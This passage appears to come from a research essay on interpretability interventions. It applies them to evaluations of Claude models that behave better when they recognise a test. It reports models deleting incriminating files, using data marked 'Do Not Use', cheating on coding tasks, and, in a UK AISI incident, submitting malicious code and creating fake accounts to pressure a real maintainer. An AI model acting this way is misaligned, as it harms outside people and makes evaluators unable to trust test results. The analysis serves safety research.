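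This comparison measures the suggestion's total effect but not which activations carry it. To look for those activations, Im and colleagues trained a small module that edits the residual stream at the middle layer. When they trained it to reproduce the other prompt's output distributions, it closed 47.8% of the gap in the DeepSeek model. When they trained it to reproduce the other prompt's activations, it matched the activations more closely but closed only 20.4% of the gap. In a Gemma model, training on activations left the outputs further from the target than making no edit. A likely reason is that the distance between activations includes every direction, whether or not later layers use it. Other methods that treat closeness to a natural state as the goal, including the counterfactual latent loss, may have the same problem.

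Im and colleagues used the module only to find candidate places to look. They then tested these candidates by patching activations between prompts in the original model, which can again create unnatural combinations.

Text can also be unnatural for a model. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios where models might threaten to expose private information, and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas into the models' written reasoning. They wrote some of these sentences by hand or took them from another context. For others, they sampled continuations from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

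Sentences from elsewhere had effects clustered near zero, while the model's own continuations had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the threats. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sampled sentences. So an unnatural intervention can make a cause look weaker as well as stronger. The comparison is imperfect because two sentences that both express doubt may differ in other content that affects the decision.

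### When two components always vary together

The main objection to all these restrictions is that they can make the researcher's question unanswerable. Suppose that two components $a$ and $b$ are equal on every natural input and can be 4, 5 or 6. Three networks could use them differently and still behave identically on all natural inputs:

| Output | Raise only $a$ from 4 to 6 | Raise both from 4 to 6 |
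|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | +4 | +4 |
| $2b$ | 0 | +4 |
| $a + b$ | +2 | +4 |

Only the unnatural experiment in the middle column distinguishes the networks. An experiment restricted to natural states must change both components, so we can't attribute the effect to either one. More data wouldn't help, because no natural input changes one without the other. Prompt changes have this problem most severely, since they usually alter many components at once.

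Researchers face the same trade-off when deciding whether to preserve correlations between input features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither choice is right in general. One choice worked better in their credit risk example, and the other worked better in their biology example.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes breaking correlations between features only within the region where data occur. In simulations, the method's scores changed less than those of the unrestricted method when the researchers altered the model outside that region. They were also closer overall to the correct values than scores from methods that preserve correlations, which were biased when features were highly correlated. But the restricted method needs room within the region to vary one feature while holding another fixed,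 and there is none when the two are always exactly equal.

One reply is to treat $a$ and $b$ as a single component and patch them together. This is often the right choice for a claim about natural use, because the two always vary together in the states the network produces. In the IOI circuit, a researcher might say that the Duplicate Token Heads together carry the repetition signal, without saying how much each head contributes. But this makes the explanation coarser. If many components vary together, the group may grow until the experiment is close to patching the whole state, which shows that the state contains the information but little about how the network processes it.

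The researcher can instead change $a$ alone and make a weaker claim. The middle column of the table correctly shows what each function depends on, which may be enough for someone who plans to delete or steer $a$. But the researcher would be wrong to add that variation in $a$ alone normally changes the output, because $a$ never varies alone unless someone intervenes.

Some claims may also remain valid when the components are separated. If later layers receive only the sum $a + b$, then raising $a$ to 6 while $b$ stays at 4 gives them 10, the same as when both are naturally 5. The experiment therefore measures a normal response to that sum, but it doesn't show that $a$ alone ever causes that response. The earlier example had the same limitation, since patching one of two cancelling coordinates gave later layers an ordinary value.

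### Natural for which inputs?

Two components that always vary together on one set of prompts may vary separately on another. For example, two heads might both signal a repeated name on IOI sentences, while on ordinary web text one of them might also respond to repeated punctuation. Patching only that head would then create a state that doesn't occur on IOI sentences but might occur on web text. A wider set of inputs can therefore make the experiment possible, but the resulting claim is about how the network behaves on that wider set.

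Every method in this section depends on a choice of reference set. Causal scrubbing can only draw activations from the dataset it is given. Luo and colleagues use a sample of web text to define natural activations. Liu and Chen acknowledge that a separate set of natural inputs would be a stricter reference than the prompt templates they intervene on. Researchers should therefore name the reference set whenever they describe a state as natural.

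The choice matters most when the behaviour under study is rare. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 10,000 because a neuron becomes far more active than usual. A reference set of 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably contain no example of this. Even with a larger set, Liu and Chen's clamping test excludes the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. The test would lower the neuron's activation to its usual range and classify the actual cause of the failure as an unnatural pathway. A diffusion model trained on common text might treat the same activation as noise and remove it.

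In that case the reference set should include activations from the failing prompt and close variants of it, because the network produced them without any intervention. A researcher could then patch between the failing prompt and a near-copy on which the model behaves normally. But the resulting mixtures would still need checking, and a rare failure may provide very few examples to check them against.

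## Applying the checks to an explanation of misbehaviour

AI developers have begun to use these interventions to explain how their models behave in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, describes one such experiment. The model had behaved very well in tests designed to tempt it into misconduct, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that examined the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic therefore tried to find out what the model would have done if it hadn't represented the situation as a test.

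### Subtracting the representation of a test

The main dataset has 100 prompts. Each one gives the model a role, such as a company's assistant, and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without any intervention, Sonnet 4.5 wrote on over 80% of the prompts that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action.

Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". For each pair, the researchers subtracted one prompt's activation at the last token from the other's.

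They then ran the model with one vector $v$ subtracted from the activation $h$ at every token position:

$$\hat h = h - \alpha v$$

They tuned the strength $\alpha$ by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent, and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. As a control, they perturbed the model along ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same length as the test-related features.

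| Condition | Mentions of a test | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | over 80% | 0% |
| Test-related vectors subtracted | significantly lower for all 14 | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Random features | smaller reductions | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (an older model), unaltered | – | about 11% |

The effect was weaker on other datasets. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, subtracting the vectors produced at most a few misaligned actions, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved on over 40% of such prompts. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, whether or not the vectors were subtracted. An earlier training version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and subtracting some vectors made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4 on the main dataset.

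Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that training also improved its behaviour in other ways. It adds that behaving better when it recognises a test doesn't require strategic deception, since the test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

### Could general disruption explain the change?

The random features are a good control for the simplest alternative explanation, that any push of this size makes the model misbehave. They produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 runs (ten features on 100 prompts each). Eight or nine in 100 is too many to put down to chance, even for the most effective of 14 vectors. The smaller effects are less certain. A vector with a true rate of 1% would produce no misaligned actions on 100 prompts about 37% of the time, so 100 prompts are too few to distinguish the vectors that scored 1% from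 those that scored 0%.

However, vectors of equal length may not disrupt a network equally. A random feature might lie mostly in directions that later layers ignore, as in Grant and colleagues' null-space example. The random features also reduced mentions of a test by less, but this could be because they had less to do with tests or because they affected the model less in general. A stricter control would be to strengthen each random feature until it changed the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as the test-related vectors did.

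The control also doesn't match the four vectors from contrasting prompts in length, because Anthropic multiplied those by a common coefficient and their lengths varied. One of them, the difference between being tested and having a conversation, produced the card's most striking example. The unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files, but with this vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

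It also deleted the files without discussing whether to, which Anthropic describes as unusual for this model when it misbehaves naturally on such prompts. The researchers suggest that the intervention may have put the model into a mode where it takes whatever actions are available, or may have damaged its reasoning somewhat. A classifier that looks for garbled text would not catch either problem.

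Another transcript is harder to explain as confusion, because the model showed that it understood the rule it broke. Anthropic also subtracted the vectors, at a lower strength, in 50 longer scenarios run by an automated auditor. In one, the model had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature subtracted, it acknowledged that using the data would violate the policy, then used it anyway. Across these scenarios, the strongest vectors increased concerning behaviour significantly more than random features did. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions. It may have done so because it took the scenario as real or because it had become less inclined to question any instructions.

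Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the altered model harmless tasks that require the same care, such as tidying a folder while leaving certain files alone. If it deleted those files too, subtracting the vectors would seem to make the model careless in general rather than specifically change how it responds to temptation. Researchers could also add the vectors instead of subtracting them. This should reduce misconduct if the vectors represent a test, but increase it if disruption is the whole explanation. Sonnet 4.5's misconduct rate was already zero, so this check would need the earlier version, which sometimes misbehaved without any intervention.

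### Does the altered state resemble ordinary use?

The counterfactual concerns a model that doesn't represent its situation as a test. Subtracting a fixed vector doesn't necessarily create that state. Suppose $v$ has length 1, and the activation's component along it, $v^\top h$, averages 4 on test prompts and 1 in ordinary use. Subtracting $8v$ takes it from 4 to −4, which is further from its ordinary value than it was before. The same subtraction also has a different effect on every prompt, as Ahmad and colleagues found for standard ablations. A more suitable replacement would set the component to its ordinary average, $\mu_{\text{real}}$:

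$$\hat h = h + \big(\mu_{\text{real}} - v^\top h\big)\,v$$

Estimating this average would require activations from real conversations. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable in the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5, which suggests that such a reference value exists. Even with the right average, the state might be unnatural, because the prompt still contains the details that made it look artificial, and other directions may still represent those details.

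For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tuned the strength of the intervention by its effects on behaviour, and didn't compare the altered activations with those from ordinary use. So the experiment doesn't show whether the model ever reaches these states on its own. The 14 vectors give some idea of whether another intervention would give the same result. They all reduced mentions of a test, but only some increased misconduct. If each had removed the same belief and changed nothing else, they should have had similar effects on behaviour.

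Anthropic offers two explanations for this disagreement. The model may represent several aspects of a test separately, with some affecting what it says and others what it does. Or some vectors may combine a representation of tests with one of ethical behaviour, so that subtracting them removes both. Anthropic considers the second less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' apparent meanings refer to good or bad conduct. That is reasonable, but a vector's label doesn't describe everything later layers do with it. In training data, for example, text about AI safety tests may often appear alongside text about behaving well.

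The 8–9% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it took these scenarios as real. The true rate could be lower, because 8–9% is the largest result from 14 vectors, at a strength chosen to produce large effects. It could also be higher, because the vectors may not have removed every representation of a test.

### Evidence from unaltered runs

Steering alone doesn't show whether these vectors matter in normal operation, so Anthropic also looked at natural variation. The researchers took ten responses from the earlier version of the model to each of the 100 prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. When the researchers measured the features only on the prompt, the prediction was even weaker but still better than chance.

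Measuring feature activations on the prompt avoids the problem that a feature might only be responding to what the model has already written. But all ten responses to a prompt share the same activations, so any success at prediction must come from differences between prompts. A scenario that looks less like a test may also offer a stronger temptation. The evidence fits the claim that the features normally restrain misconduct, but it can't rule out this confounding.

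Of the four claims an intervention might support, the published results therefore establish dependence and limited control on some datasets. They weakly support natural use. For the claim about one response, such as the refusal to delete files, they show what the model did under one override but not what it would have done if the scenario had seemed real.

They also don't show whether the representation acts directly or through the model's own words. Anthropic points out that misconduct might fall because the model internally recognises a test, or because writing "this is a test" affects what it writes next. The file-deletion case slightly favours the internal explanation, because the unaltered response never mentioned a test. A better experiment would be to remove such remarks from unaltered responses, let the model continue, and measure whether its actions change.

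Models whose behaviour outside tests is already known would also help, because researchers can check whether steering recovers that behaviour or produces something new. Hua describes a project that deliberately trained such models to act differently in tests, then worked on steering them.

### What later system cards add

Anthropic continued this line of work in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, which has sections on inhibiting representations of being tested and on measuring awareness that the model doesn't express. The headline figure in its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 instead comes from scoring transcripts. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,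 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

A score of 6 or more is supposed to mean that the internal evidence connects this awareness to a concrete action. But the score is a judgement about an unaltered run, so it can't show what the model would have done without the awareness. cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. So a rising percentage is a reason to run the intervention again, with a replacement value taken from ordinary use.

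### Changing what the prompt says about the situation

A researcher can also change the evidence that a situation is a test without intervening on the activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does this by adding a single line to the start of a coding task where models tend to cheat, telling the model that the task belongs to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

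The comparison didn't overwrite any activations, so an unnatural mixture of states can't explain the drop, but it also doesn't show which representation mediates the effect. The model might recognise a test from the added line, or might simply learn from it that its conduct matters as well as its score. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice describes the result as tentative and the added line as far from the model's usual input.

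The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used prompt changes to investigate a real incident. In July 2026 it was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its cyber tests gave models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

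The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that belief caused the attacks, correcting it should reduce them. UK AISI therefore replayed the scenario in simulation and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not lower the attack rate.

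This result is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because nobody had told it that the target was real, and it suggests that adding such a warning would not be an adequate safeguard. But it doesn't show that a representation of the target as simulated had no influence. The warning could reduce attacks through that representation only if it changed the representation and the representation affected the decision, and a null result doesn't show which of these conditions failed.

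The model may have disbelieved the sentence. In the replay it would have been right to, because the target there was simulated, unlike the one in July. Or it may have accepted the sentence and attacked anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second possibility. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So it could often reach the right conclusion, but asking directly also changes the prompt, and the model may not have represented that conclusion while carrying out the task.

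They also found that the model gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. These justifications might have led to the attacks, or the model might have produced them after something else had determined that it would attack. Changing the prompt can't show which happened, because the altered sentence can affect both the justification and the action.

An internal experiment could follow up on the replay. Researchers would first find a representation that distinguishes real from simulated targets and check whether AISI's added sentence changes it. Then, in the original scenario, they would set the representation to its value for a real target. If the sentence left the representation unchanged but setting it directly reduced attacks, the model probably disbelieved the sentence. If the sentence and the direct intervention both changed the representation and the attacks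 continued, the belief that the targets are simulated would look much less important. Either result would need the controls that the Sonnet 4.5 experiment needed.

The effect could also be the opposite of the one in the Sonnet 4.5 results. There, representing a situation as a test seems to have reduced misconduct, whereas in AISI's scenario, treating people as simulated may have served as an excuse for it. A vector such as "Fake or suspicious content" could contribute to both effects, so subtracting it might increase misconduct in the first case and reduce it in the second.

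UK AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs more often described the situation as a test. As with Sonnet 4.5, this leaves open whether the improvement comes from better conduct in general or from better recognition of tests. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour that has already occurred as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This advice doesn't depend on knowing the internal mechanism, because in July the model applied the same reasoning to real people.
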